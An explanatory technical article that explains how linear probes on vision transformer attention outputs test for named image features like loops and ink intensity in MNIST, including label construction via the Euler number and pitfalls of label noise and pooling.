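# Testing whether attention outputs encode named image features such as loops and intensity

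## What is a probe, and what question does it answer?

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries some property of the input. People must define and label the property in advance, such as whether a photograph contains a face or whether a handwritten digit has a closed loop. Researchers call such a property a concept or a named feature. Probes are a tool of interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, counts them among the field's most widely used tools for analyzing representations.

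Suppose a network classifies the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 grayscale images. The claim that one of its parts detects loops is plausible, since 0s and 8s have loops and 1s normally don't, but it can be wrong. Teaching material often suggests this kind of claim. 3Blue1Brown's online introduction, *But what is a Neural Network?*, explains the middle layers of a digit network through the hope that some neuron will activate for any image with a loop near the top. Kanari (2025), in the Oxford lecture slides *Neural Networks*, lists loop detection among the things hidden layers can respond to. In 3Blue1Brown's follow-up, *Analyzing our neural network*, the same small network classifies about 96% of new images correctly, but its first-layer weights look almost random and show nothing like the little edges from which the loops were supposed to be built. Kanari's slides similarly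 caution that patterns that look noisy can still perform well.

A probe is a simple predictor of a label, such as whether an image contains a loop, from a network's activity at one place. The researcher runs many labeled images through the network, records the activity, fits the probe to these recordings, and tests it on images that were not used to fit it. Inspecting the weights instead is a weak test, because information about loops may be spread across dozens of neurons, none of which looks like a loop detector, and a neuron whose weights form a ring may respond to many other things.

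### Activations, tokens and attention outputs

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new list. The numbers a layer outputs for a given image are its activations, and the vector of these activations is the layer's representation of that image. In a simple digit network, the first list holds the brightness of the image's 784 pixels, and the last holds ten scores, one per digit. Any information about loops that reaches the output has to pass through the lists in between.

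A vision transformer arranges these lists by image region. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. A small version for MNIST, with sizes chosen for illustration, could divide each image into 16 patches of 7 × 7 pixels. A learned linear map turns the 49 pixel values of each patch into 64 numbers, and the network adds a vector marking the patch's position. A seventeenth vector, the class token, starts out the same for every image, and the network classifies the image from this token's final state. The tokens pass through four layers, each with an attention step and then a small feedforward network that processes every token separately. The network adds the output of each step to the token's existing vector.

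The attention step follows a formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Three learned linear maps give every token $i$ a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. An attention head then computes

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one for each token $i$; they are the shares with which token $i$ draws on every token $j$. The attention output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors. If a token draws on three others with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is (1.2, 0.5). (These numbers are illustrative too.) A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs end to end and applies one more linear map,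 which gives the attention output of the layer as a whole.

A heat map of attention weights shows which tokens a token draws from, but not the information it receives. The same weights applied to different value vectors would give a different output. For loops, attention outputs are more promising to test than weights, because a loop usually spans several patches and tokens exchange information only through attention. The class token is the clearest case. It starts out identical for every image, so everything in it that depends on the image came through attention outputs.

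### The linear probe

Let $h$ be the vector under test, for instance the 64 numbers of the attention output at the class token in the third layer. A linear probe for the presence of a loop computes

$$\hat p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $\hat p$ comes close to 1 for images with a loop and close to 0 for the rest. This is ordinary logistic regression with activations in place of the usual input variables. For a feature with more than two values, a softmax takes the place of $\sigma$ and yields one probability per value. For a quantity such as the intensity of the ink, the probe drops the squashing function and predicts $\hat y=w\cdot h+b$, typically by least squares. The labels come from outside the network: a program can count enclosed regions and average pixel brightness.

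Two recent studies illustrate the two forms of probe, classification and regression. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tests a vision-language model, which takes images and text together, on pictures of construction hazards. For every block of the model's image encoder, the study averages the activations over all tokens, standardizes them, and fits a logistic regression to classify whether a worker, or an excavator, is present. *What DINO saw* (2026) uses regression to predict a patch's horizontal or vertical position in the image from its activations.

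Three scores are common, all of them computed on images that the fitting did not use. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and it depends on how common the feature is: if 60% of the test images had no loop, a probe that always answered "no loop" would reach 60%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a loop gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Regression probes usually come with

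$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the mean $\bar y$. On new images it can fall below 0.

The network stays frozen while the probe trains, so none of the network's weights change. Networks learn by passing an error signal, the gradient, backward through their layers and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. If the probe's gradient reached the network, training the probe would also change the network to make loops easier to read, and a good score would partly reflect that change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because probes have adjustable parts of their own but should not change what they measure. A researcher either blocks the gradient in software or saves the activations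 to disk and trains the probe on them. Saving is also faster. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through one large network, but could read some 6,000 a second from stored activations.

A linear probe is also easier to fit reliably. Fitting a linear classifier with the standard cross-entropy loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A low score therefore reflects the activations and the data rather than an unlucky training run.

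The probe's boundary between "loop" and "no loop" is a flat surface in activation space. The fitted weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to that surface and points in the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) named this direction the concept activation vector (CAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collect examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images, train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and take the vector orthogonal to the boundary. A few dozen images can be enough. Kim and colleagues point out that replacing the concept examples with random images also produces a CAV, so finding a direction is not evidence that it means anything.

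### From class labels to named features

Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe at each layer of several image classifiers to predict the same class labels the network had learned to predict, rather than features such as loops or stripes. In ResNet-50, a deep network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, the probe's error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the sixteenth and last, and it fell almost steadily in between. Some of that decline may come from the size of the representation, since the last block has 2,048 channels and the first has 256. The regularity is still striking, because training directly optimizes only the final layer's output to make the classes separable.

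The probes did better on later layers, even though those layers are computed entirely from earlier ones and so cannot contain more information about the image. Alain and Bengio explain that a probe measures how accessible information is to a linear classifier, not how much information there is. The raw pixels of a digit fully determine whether it has a loop, and a short program can work this out from them, so the input trivially contains information about loops. A linear probe measures only how well a weighted sum of the chosen activations predicts whether new images contain a loop.

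Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, repeated the layer-by-layer exercise on a pretrained vision transformer with 86 million weights and found that deeper layers do not always give better probes. The last layers were best when the network had been trained further on the dataset being tested. Without that training, middle layers often did better on images unlike those in the original training set. The study also probed each component inside a layer. At its best layer, the attention output gave 91.98% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, against 92.07% for the output of the complete block. The attention output did better on images degraded with speckle noise (61.85% against 59.80%) and worse on sketches (30.95% against 32.99%). Attention outputs can therefore hold nearly as much readable class information as the full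 block, which makes them a reasonable place to look for loops, but these results do not show that they encode loops.

The same method works for properties other than class labels. Alain and Bengio noted that their probes would work with any set of labels, and according to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), language researchers had been fitting classifiers to word representations to predict grammatical properties since 2015. The choice of label does affect what a researcher can learn. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) probes for the coordinates of points in a chart, at every layer of both the image encoder and the language model that follows it. If a model misreads a chart, the probes can help tell whether the encoder never represented the positions or the language model failed to extract them.

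### Four claims that a score might support

If the loop probe on the third layer's attention output scores well on new images, the loop can be decoded from those activations. People commonly take such a result to also support the claims that the activations represent the loop linearly, that they represent it separately from its correlates, and that the network uses it, but none of these follows directly from the probe's score.

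Decodability is measured by how often a stated kind of predictor, fitted to these activations, gets the label right on new images. That score is the evidence, and its strength depends on comparisons, including how well the same probe does on arbitrary labels. A low score is harder to interpret because the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions that a weak probe does not justify.

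A linear probe's success shows that a flat boundary separates most of the images, but it does not establish linear layout. Linear layout usually means that one direction represents the loop, so that closing the gap in an open-topped 4 shifts the activations in much the same way as closing the gap in a badly drawn 0. Suppose instead that the activations only form ten tight clusters, one per digit. In a space of 64 dimensions, a flat boundary can split ten cluster centers in general position into any two groups, so a probe could put 0, 6, 8 and 9 on one side and score well without any such direction. Comparing different kinds of probes helps a little. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which attaches probes to the outputs of single attention heads among other places, fits small nonlinear networks alongside the linear probes and treats a difference between their scores as a sign of distributed or nonlinear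 encoding. Finding no difference would not rule out the ten clusters.

The ten clusters also undermine the claim of separate representation, since the probe there detects loops only through the identity of the digit. Intensity is correlated with other features too, such as stroke thickness, because a thick stroke raises the average brightness of an image even if the ink is no brighter. Real CAVs show the same entanglement. Kim and colleagues learned a direction for "CEO" from photographs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties CEOs wear. They also report that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often yield directions far from orthogonal. This isn't a defect when comparing the two concepts, but it is a serious problem for a claim that the network represents loops as such.

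A probe's performance alone cannot establish that a network uses the information the probe finds, because the probe's training never involves the network's answer. The researcher extracts activations and fits a second model to them, and Belinkov calls this disconnect from the network's original task a main limitation of the method. Alain and Bengio, for example, fitted probes to the random layers of a small MNIST network that had received no training. The probes brought the error in predicting the digit down from 8% to 2%, even though the network could not yet classify digits. A trained network can likewise carry the brightness of the ink from layer to layer as a leftover of the input, with no effect on which digit it reports. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (2026), which fits linear classifiers to visual attention features, therefore adds a separate test with parts of the image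 masked.

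## How are loops and intensity turned into labels?

MNIST labels each image only with its digit, so anyone probing for loops or intensity has to compute those labels from the pixels. The choice of rule matters because two reasonable definitions of intensity can produce different rankings of the same images, and whether a 6 counts as having a loop can depend on a single gray pixel.

### Measuring strokes

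Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Morpho-MNIST*, built a set of measuring tools for MNIST to find out which properties of handwriting a model has learned. At 28 × 28 pixels a stroke is only a few pixels wide, so direct measurements would be inaccurate and would jump in coarse steps. Their pipeline therefore works at a higher resolution:

1. Upscale the image, for example by a factor of four to 112 × 112 pixels, with smooth interpolation.
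2. Binarize it. Pixels above half the image's intensity range (128 for most images) become ink and the rest become background. This threshold keeps thin or faint digits from vanishing.
3. Compute the distance transform, which gives each ink pixel its straight-line distance to the nearest edge of the stroke.
4. Extract the skeleton, the line of points that are equally far from two or more edge points. It runs along the middle of the stroke.

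Thickness is twice the average distance along the skeleton. A stroke 3 pixels wide in the original is 12 wide after upscaling, so the distance at its middle is about 6, and doubling that gives 12. Length is the sum of the distances between neighboring skeleton pixels, so a diagonal step counts as √2. Counting pixels instead would make a diagonal stroke seem shorter than the same stroke drawn upright.

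Slant comes from the way the ink drifts sideways from row to row:

$$\alpha=\arctan\left(-\frac{\sum p\,(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sum p\,(y-\bar y)^2}\right),$$

where $p$ is the value of the pixel in column $x$ and row $y$, and $(\bar x,\bar y)$ is the center of the ink. Row numbers increase downward, and the minus sign makes a forward lean positive. For width and height, the program fits a parallelogram with horizontal top and bottom and with sides tilted by $\alpha$, leaving out 1% of the ink at each end in both directions. An upright box would make a slanted 1 look wide. Height varies little in any case, because the makers of MNIST had already scaled the digits to fit a 20 × 20 box.

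*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still uses these measures. It edits digits until a classifier changes its answer, then checks how much of the handwriting style has survived. Its basic method has an average relative error of 0.08 for thickness and 2.50 for slant. The slant error is probably so large mainly because many digits are nearly upright, and dividing by an angle close to zero inflates any error. A slant probe scored by relative error would have the same problem, which using an error in degrees or an $R^2$ would avoid.

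### Two definitions of intensity

The simplest intensity label is the mean over the whole image,

$$m=\frac{1}{784}\sum_{p=1}^{784}x_p .$$

Mean intensity is a linear function of the pixels, with the same weight on each, so a linear probe on the raw image can reproduce it perfectly. An attention layer can also pass it on with little computation. If a head in the small vision transformer spread its weights evenly over the 16 patches, its output would be the average of their value vectors. That average is linear in the pixels, apart from the normalization that most transformers apply first. A high score for mean intensity is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned.

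The mean also mixes brightness with the amount of ink. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, use a measure that separates the two better. They take the ink mask from the binarization step and define intensity as the median brightness of the pixels inside it. The difference is easy to see in three made-up digits, each with ink of uniform brightness:

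| Digit (illustrative) | Ink pixels | Brightness of ink | Mean over image | Median over ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin and bright | 100 | 200 | 25.5 | 200 |
| Thick and bright | 150 | 200 | 38.3 | 200 |
| Thick and dim | 150 | 133 | 25.4 | 133 |

By the mean, the thin bright digit and the thick dim one are practically equal. By the median, the two bright digits are.

The median is not a linear function of the pixels. In a linear function, raising one pixel by 10 always has the same effect, whatever the other pixels are. Raising the brightest ink pixel by 10 doesn't change the median, but raising the middle one can. A pixel that crosses the threshold also changes which pixels are counted. A probe that predicts the median well from attention outputs therefore predicts a quantity that no fixed weighted sum of pixels gives exactly.

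The median still depends partly on thickness. In a very thin stroke, gray edge pixels make up a larger share of the ink, which can lower the median. Most strokes in ordinary MNIST are also close to white, so the median has little range for a probe to predict. Pawlowski and colleagues increased the range by rescaling each image to a chosen median and clamping the result between 0 and 255. However, rescaling can also change the measured thickness. If the median rises from 200 to 250, an edge pixel at 110 rises to about 138 and crosses the threshold of 128, so the brighter digit measures slightly thicker.

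Their dataset was not meant to separate the two properties. Pawlowski and colleagues wanted a known causal link to test their models on, so they made thickness $t$ determine intensity $i$, up to some noise $\epsilon$:

$$i=191\,\sigma(0.5\,\epsilon+2t-5)+64 .$$

With the noise at zero, a thickness of 1.5 gives an intensity of about 87, 2.5 gives about 160, and 3.5 gives about 232. A probe trained on these images could predict the median quite well from thickness alone. Defining intensity carefully removes the confounding built into the measure, but thickness and intensity are still correlated in the data. A researcher could remove that correlation by sampling the two independently.

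### Counting loops with the Euler number

The classical tool for counting loops is the Euler number of a black-and-white image, which is the number of connected pieces of ink minus the number of holes. A 1 drawn in a single stroke has an Euler number of 1, a 0 has 1 − 1 = 0, and an 8 has 1 − 2 = −1.

A program can find the Euler number without tracing any outline. Gray (1971), in *Local Properties of Binary Images in Two Dimensions*, introduced a method that only counts small patterns. It slides a 2 × 2 window over the image, including a border of background, and counts three kinds of window. Let $Q_1$ be the number of windows with exactly one ink pixel, $Q_3$ the number with exactly three, and $Q_D$ the number with two ink pixels on a diagonal. Then

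$$E_4=\frac{Q_1-Q_3+2Q_D}{4},\qquad E_8=\frac{Q_1-Q_3-2Q_D}{4}.$$

$E_4$ is for 4-connected ink, where pixels belong together only if they share an edge. Landini gives this version in *Euler.ijm*, a short image-analysis script. $E_8$ is for 8-connected ink, where touching at a corner is enough. Zhang, Moss and Stoecker (2001) state this version in *A Novel Morphological Operator to Calculate Euler Number* and credit Gray with the method.

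The smallest loop is a 3 × 3 square of ink with its center missing:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the border, the window has 16 positions. It contains one ink pixel at each of the four outer corners, so $Q_1=4$, and three at each of the four positions that include the center, so $Q_3=4$. At the other eight positions it contains two ink pixels side by side, which do not count. No position has a diagonal pair, so both formulas give (4 − 4)/4 = 0, which matches one component minus one hole.

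The reason this works is Euler's formula for graphs drawn in the plane. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, gives a proof for 4-connected ink. Place a vertex on each ink pixel and an edge between pixels that share a side. Euler's formula makes the number of vertices, minus edges, plus enclosed faces, equal to the number of connected pieces. Every enclosed face is either a solid 2 × 2 block or a hole. Moving the holes to the other side leaves

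$$E_4=\text{ink pixels}-\text{adjacent pairs}+\text{solid }2\times2\text{ blocks}.$$

For the ring, this is 8 − 8 + 0 = 0. The window formula follows because each pixel lies in four windows, each adjacent pair in two, and each solid block in one. A window with one ink pixel therefore contributes 1/4, one with three contributes 3/4 − 2/2 = −1/4, and one with two diagonal ink pixels contributes 2/4. Windows with two side-by-side ink pixels or a solid block contribute zero.

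### What Minsky and Papert proved

The Euler number is of special interest in the theory of neural networks. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied simple networks that add up weighted pieces of evidence, each based on a limited number of pixels, and compare the sum with a threshold. Their paper *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* defines the order of a property as the smallest pixel limit that still allows such a network to compute it. Convexity, for instance, has order at most three.

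They proved that connectedness, whether all the ink forms one piece, has no finite order. As images grow, some of the pieces of evidence must depend on more and more pixels. They also proved that the only topological properties of finite order are functions of the Euler number. (A topological property is one that survives any stretching or bending that neither tears the figure nor joins its parts.)

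If the ink is all in one piece, an image has a loop exactly when its Euler number (components minus holes) is below 1, and evidence from four pixels at a time is enough to test this. If the ink may be in several pieces, having a loop is a property with no finite order, meaning that no fixed number of pixels at a time is enough for images of every size. The Euler number alone then doesn't determine whether an image has a loop. A ring with a separate dot beside it has two components and one hole, so its Euler number is 1, the same as for a dot alone, which has no loop.

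A linear probe on raw pixels has order one, since each term depends on a single pixel, and it cannot detect loops in general. The proof uses four images: a complete ring at the top, a complete ring at the bottom, the left halves of both rings, and the right halves of both. The first two images together contain the same pixels as the last two, so any weighted sum of pixels has the same total over each pair. A correct detector would have to put both ring images above its threshold and both half-ring images at or below it, which is impossible if the totals are equal. A pixel probe can still score well on ordinary MNIST because loops correlate with certain digits.

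These limits do not apply to a probe on attention outputs, because the network has already combined the pixels nonlinearly. A related limit applies to the network itself. Liu draws on results showing that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate transformers that have fixed depth and limited numerical precision and answer in a single pass. Such circuits can compute the Euler number. But if these transformers could count connected pieces in images of every size, two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different would be equal.

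The theorem concerns ever-larger images, so it is weak guidance for images of 28 × 28 pixels. Liu asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reasons in text before answering, for the Euler number and the number of components of the same grids, which ranged from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 cells. It got both right on all 40 grids in the main test set.

### Where loop labels go wrong

Handwriting varies gradually, but the loop label has only two values, so a single pixel can flip it. Removing the middle pixel from the right side of the 3 × 3 ring leaves 7 pixels and 6 adjacent pairs, so the Euler number rises from 0 to 7 − 6 = 1 and the loop disappears. A 6 also loses its loop if its tail stops one pixel short of the stem. The image hardly changes, so there is little reason to expect a network to represent the two versions very differently.

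The threshold often decides such cases. If the pixel in the gap of the 6 has a brightness of 120, a threshold of 128 leaves the loop open and a threshold of 110 closes it. But lowering the threshold also turns gray pixels inside small loops into ink and can fill the upper loop of a cramped 8. Half the intensity range is a sensible threshold for keeping faint strokes, but Castro and colleagues did not choose it to preserve loops. Their thickening operation, which roughly doubles the stroke width, can also close small holes, so a researcher who edits the images has to recompute the loop labels.

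The connectivity rule matters wherever strokes touch only at a corner. If the ring loses a corner pixel instead of a side pixel, the two neighbors of the missing corner still touch diagonally. The ring is then open if ink is 4-connected ($E_4=1$) and closed if it is 8-connected ($E_8=0$). Zhang and colleagues explain that the background has to follow the opposite rule so that a closed curve separates its inside from its outside. If diagonal contact counted for both, the ink would form a closed ring, but the background inside it would still connect to the background outside through the missing corner.

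Software can make this choice without the user noticing. The Euler number function in Octave Forge (*Function File*), for example, uses 8-connected ink by default. The choice should matter less on the upscaled image, because smoothing turns many diagonal contacts into either full joins or gaps.

Stray marks and gaps between strokes cause a different error, because the shortcut "holes = 1 − Euler number" assumes that the ink is in one piece. A 0 with a speck beside it has an Euler number of 1, so it gets the label "no loop". A 5 with a gap between its two strokes has an Euler number of 2, so the shortcut returns −1 holes. Counting holes directly is safer. A program fills the background inward from the border, and any background it cannot reach is a hole. This method assumes that the border is background. *A novel bit-quad-based Euler number computing algorithm* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2015)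 makes that assumption explicit, and the margin around MNIST digits normally satisfies it.

Liu checked each Euler number against a separate count of components and holes. The same check would catch programming errors in loop labels, but it cannot settle whether a nearly closed 6 should count as closed.

People also disagree about such cases. One annotator may judge only the ink and call the 6 open, while another recognizes a 6 and calls its loop closed because the writer evidently meant to close it. The second annotator is partly labeling the digit, which is a problem for a test of loops. It helps to give annotators enlarged images and written instructions, such as a rule that any visible gap makes a loop open. If two annotators make random errors independently, each at rate $\eta$, they disagree on a share $2\eta(1-\eta)$ of the images. A disagreement of 10% would then imply an error rate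 of about 5% each. The true rate is higher if both tend to make the same mistakes on ambiguous digits.

### How label noise limits the score

Suppose that a random share $\eta$ of the test labels is wrong, regardless of the image. A probe that is right about the actual loops with probability $a$ then agrees with the labels with probability

$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta=\eta+a(1-2\eta).$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores 95%, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. When a probe scores 95%, the missing 5% could therefore come entirely from wrong labels, so it isn't evidence that the network represents loops imperfectly.

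Wrong labels can lower the AUC far more when the feature is rare. If 40% of the images have loops and 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect probe reaches an AUC of about 0.95. If only 5% have loops, as might happen in a test set restricted to digits that normally have none, the same error rate means that half of the images labeled "loop" have no loop, and a perfect probe reaches only about 0.75.

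Random error in measuring intensity adds variance that no probe can predict. If the true values have variance $V$ and the error has variance $N$, the best $R^2$ to expect is $V/(V+N)$. For example, if the true values have a standard deviation of 30 gray levels across digits and the error has a standard deviation of 10, the best expected $R^2$ is 900/1000, or 0.9.

Wrong labels do less harm in the training set than in the test set. Random flips in the training labels at a rate below one half pull the probabilities toward 50%, but they don't move the point where "loop" becomes the more likely answer. A probe flexible enough to fit the probabilities can therefore still learn the right boundary given enough images. Flips in the test set lower the expected score of any better-than-chance probe, however much data there is. If there is only time to check some labels by hand, the test labels should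 be checked first.

A probe can learn systematic labeling errors and still score close to 100%. For example, if a program labels every 6 with a faint join as open, the probe can learn that rule, even though the labels don't always match the feature they are named after. To see how much the labels depend on the rule, a researcher can compute them at several thresholds and under both connectivity rules, then count the images whose label changes. Scoring the probe separately on those images and on the rest shows whether its mistakes are mainly on digits with ambiguous loops.

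## How is a probe trained on attention outputs?

An attention layer computes several sets of numbers before its final output, and a probe can be trained on any of them. Suppose each layer of the small MNIST vision transformer has four heads, and each head outputs 16 numbers per token. The table compares these illustrative sizes with those of ViT-B, a common network with 86 million weights that splits each image into 196 patches.

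| Attachment point | Small MNIST transformer | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of one head, all tokens | 17 × 17 = 289 | 197 × 197 = 38,809 |
| Output of one head, per token | 16 | 64 |
| All heads joined end to end, per token | 64 | 768 |
| Layer output after the output matrix, per token | 64 | 768 |
| Residual stream (running sum of all layers), per token | 64 | 768 |

### Where to attach the probe

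A probe on the attention weights tests whether the presence of a loop affects which tokens the model attends to. It can succeed even if the model computes nothing specific to loops. For example, if the class token gives more weight to patches with ink than to empty ones, its 16 patch weights form a coarse 4 × 4 picture of the digit, which may be enough for the probe to detect a loop. A failure is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode loops, because the weights leave out the value vectors and don't directly determine the model's output, as Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) point out in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*.

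*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, a student project, averaged a vision-language model's attention maps over heads and fitted a logistic regression to them at each of 36 layers. The probes could predict how many shapes a picture contained, but they were close to chance on which way an arrow pointed. The model answered 92.1% of the arrow questions correctly. It may have carried the direction in the value vectors or relied on the wording of the question, or the averaging may have erased the direction from the maps.

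If a probe succeeds on the output of one head, that head carries readable information about loops. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses linear probes to look for heads in an image generator that encode the presence of a requested concept. A failure applies only to the head tested, since the loop may be readable only from several heads together, for instance if one responds to the left side of a ring and another to the right.

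Joining the heads end to end covers that case. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose the joined vector partly for this reason, and partly because it still shows which numbers came from which head. A linear probe's score is then a sum with one term per head, plus the offset:

$$w\cdot z = w_1\cdot z_1+w_2\cdot z_2+w_3\cdot z_3+w_4\cdot z_4 .$$

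Comparing the average of each term on images with and without loops shows how much each head adds to the gap between the two groups. If two heads carry the same information, the fit may split the weight between them or put most of it on one, so a small term does not mean that a head lacks the information.

The layer then multiplies the joined vector by its output matrix $W_O$. If $W_O$ is invertible, any weighted sum of the 64 numbers before the multiplication is also a weighted sum of the 64 numbers after it, so an unpenalized linear probe can do equally well on either set. If a probe can detect loops before the multiplication but not after it, the heads compute something about loops, but $W_O$ has either removed that information or shrunk it so much that the penalty on large weights keeps the probe from using it.

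A hook is a small function that records activations during a run. When attached to an attention module, it usually records the output after $W_O$. Recording the joined heads instead requires a pre-hook on the output matrix, which captures the matrix's input. PyTorch's built-in attention module never calls that matrix as a separate module, so a pre-hook there records nothing.

The residual stream is the vector to which every attention and feedforward step adds its output. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) describes it as the central state that all parts of the network read from and write to. If a probe succeeds on the stream, the loop is readable at that depth, but any earlier step may have supplied the information. Comparing the stream just before and just after an attention step helps isolate what that step added. If a probe fails on the stream but succeeds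 on the attention output, the other contributions to the sum may be obscuring the signal or canceling it.

A linear probe's failure is especially hard to interpret in early layers. *iLens* (2026) tested five sets of visual concepts. Its results suggest that early layers hold concept information that the tested linear readouts miss but later nonlinear computation can recover.

Class labels can usually be read more accurately from other points in a model than from attention outputs. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted nearly 90,000 probes at eight points in the blocks of 15 vision models. Across 270 pairs of model and dataset, the attention output was the best point in 7.4% of cases, compared with 64.8% for the activation inside the feedforward network. That activation is usually a much longer vector than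 the attention output, but length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the equally long vector just before the activation was best in only 0.4% of cases. The reason to probe attention outputs for loops is to learn what attention passes on, even if loops are easier to read elsewhere.

### Turning 17 tokens into one input

Each image produces 17 token vectors, but the loop label applies to the whole image. The simplest solution is to train the probe on only the class token's vector. In the last layer, only this token's attention output can affect the network's answer, because the network classifies from the class token alone. Joining all 17 vectors would keep all the information but give the probe 1,088 inputs instead of 64.

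Averaging the patch tokens suits features that are spread over the image, such as ink intensity, but dilutes local ones. Suppose one patch out of 16 carries a signal of size $s$ and every patch has independent noise of size $\sigma$. Averaging shrinks the signal to $s/16$ but the noise only to $\sigma/4$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of what it was in the patch with the signal. Two scores for "the attention output" can differ for this reason alone. The earlier study by Odonnat and colleagues used the class token, while the later one averaged the patch tokens and left out the class token.

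A third option is to let the probe learn which tokens to use. In its simplest form, attentive probing adds one trainable query vector $u$ and computes

$$a_j=\frac{\exp(u\cdot h_j)}{\sum_m \exp(u\cdot h_m)},\qquad y=\sum_j a_j h_j ,$$

where $h_j$ is the vector of patch $j$ and $y$ goes to the linear classifier. Larger versions use several queries and a trainable value matrix. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compared many such methods. The scores below are for predicting ImageNet classes from the final patch tokens of a frozen ViT-B that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images, a method called MAE.

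| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean over patches | 66.7% |
| Class token | 67.7% |
| One learned query | 71.7% |
| 12 learned queries with a value matrix | 75.1% |
| 64 learned queries with a value matrix | 75.6% |

The gain from learned pooling depends strongly on how the network was trained. For DINO, which trains a representation of the whole image, accuracy rose only from 77.3% to 77.8%. The choice of probe can also change which network ranks higher. MAE scored below BYOL with a plain linear probe (67.7% against 74.3%) but slightly above it with learned pooling (75.6% against 75.1%). This is probably because MAE leaves class information spread over the patches, and a single fixed vector misses much of it.

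However, learned pooling also makes the probe itself stronger. The weights $a_j$ change from image to image, so the probe is no longer linear in the activations. It can locate the relevant patch, which the network may never have done. For example, given only the initial patch vectors, before any attention, a learned query could put its weight on patches with ink and average their brightness. The result would be close to the median ink intensity, but the probe would have computed it, not the network.

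Extra parameters add to this. A linear loop probe on 64 numbers has 65 parameters, while one with four queries and a 64 × 64 value matrix has 4,417. Small gains in accuracy may not reflect the network at all. In the same study, adding a value matrix to the plain mean raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. The gain probably came from how the training ran, because a linear map followed by a linear classifier can express only what the classifier alone can.

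### Reliable signals in a few tokens

A probe can also score every token with the same linear direction and keep only the highest score. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that this works better than averaging in several large models. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. For linear directions in the vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the results on two image collections were:

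| Token score used | COCO (everyday scenes) | OpenSurfaces (surfaces and materials) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Class token | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random token | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Most tokens that show a concept do not score unusually high for it. On OpenSurfaces, even at the best depth, only about 40% of them scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. For most concepts, detection worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of tokens showing the concept passed, because a lower one let in too many tokens that didn't show it. Results for directions from sparse autoencoders, however, hardly depended on the threshold.

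Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention heads that both look for a concept direction and write along it. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, such a head changes it to

$$s_i' = s_i+\lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}s_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\gamma s_i s_j)}{\sum_m\exp(\gamma s_i s_m)},$$

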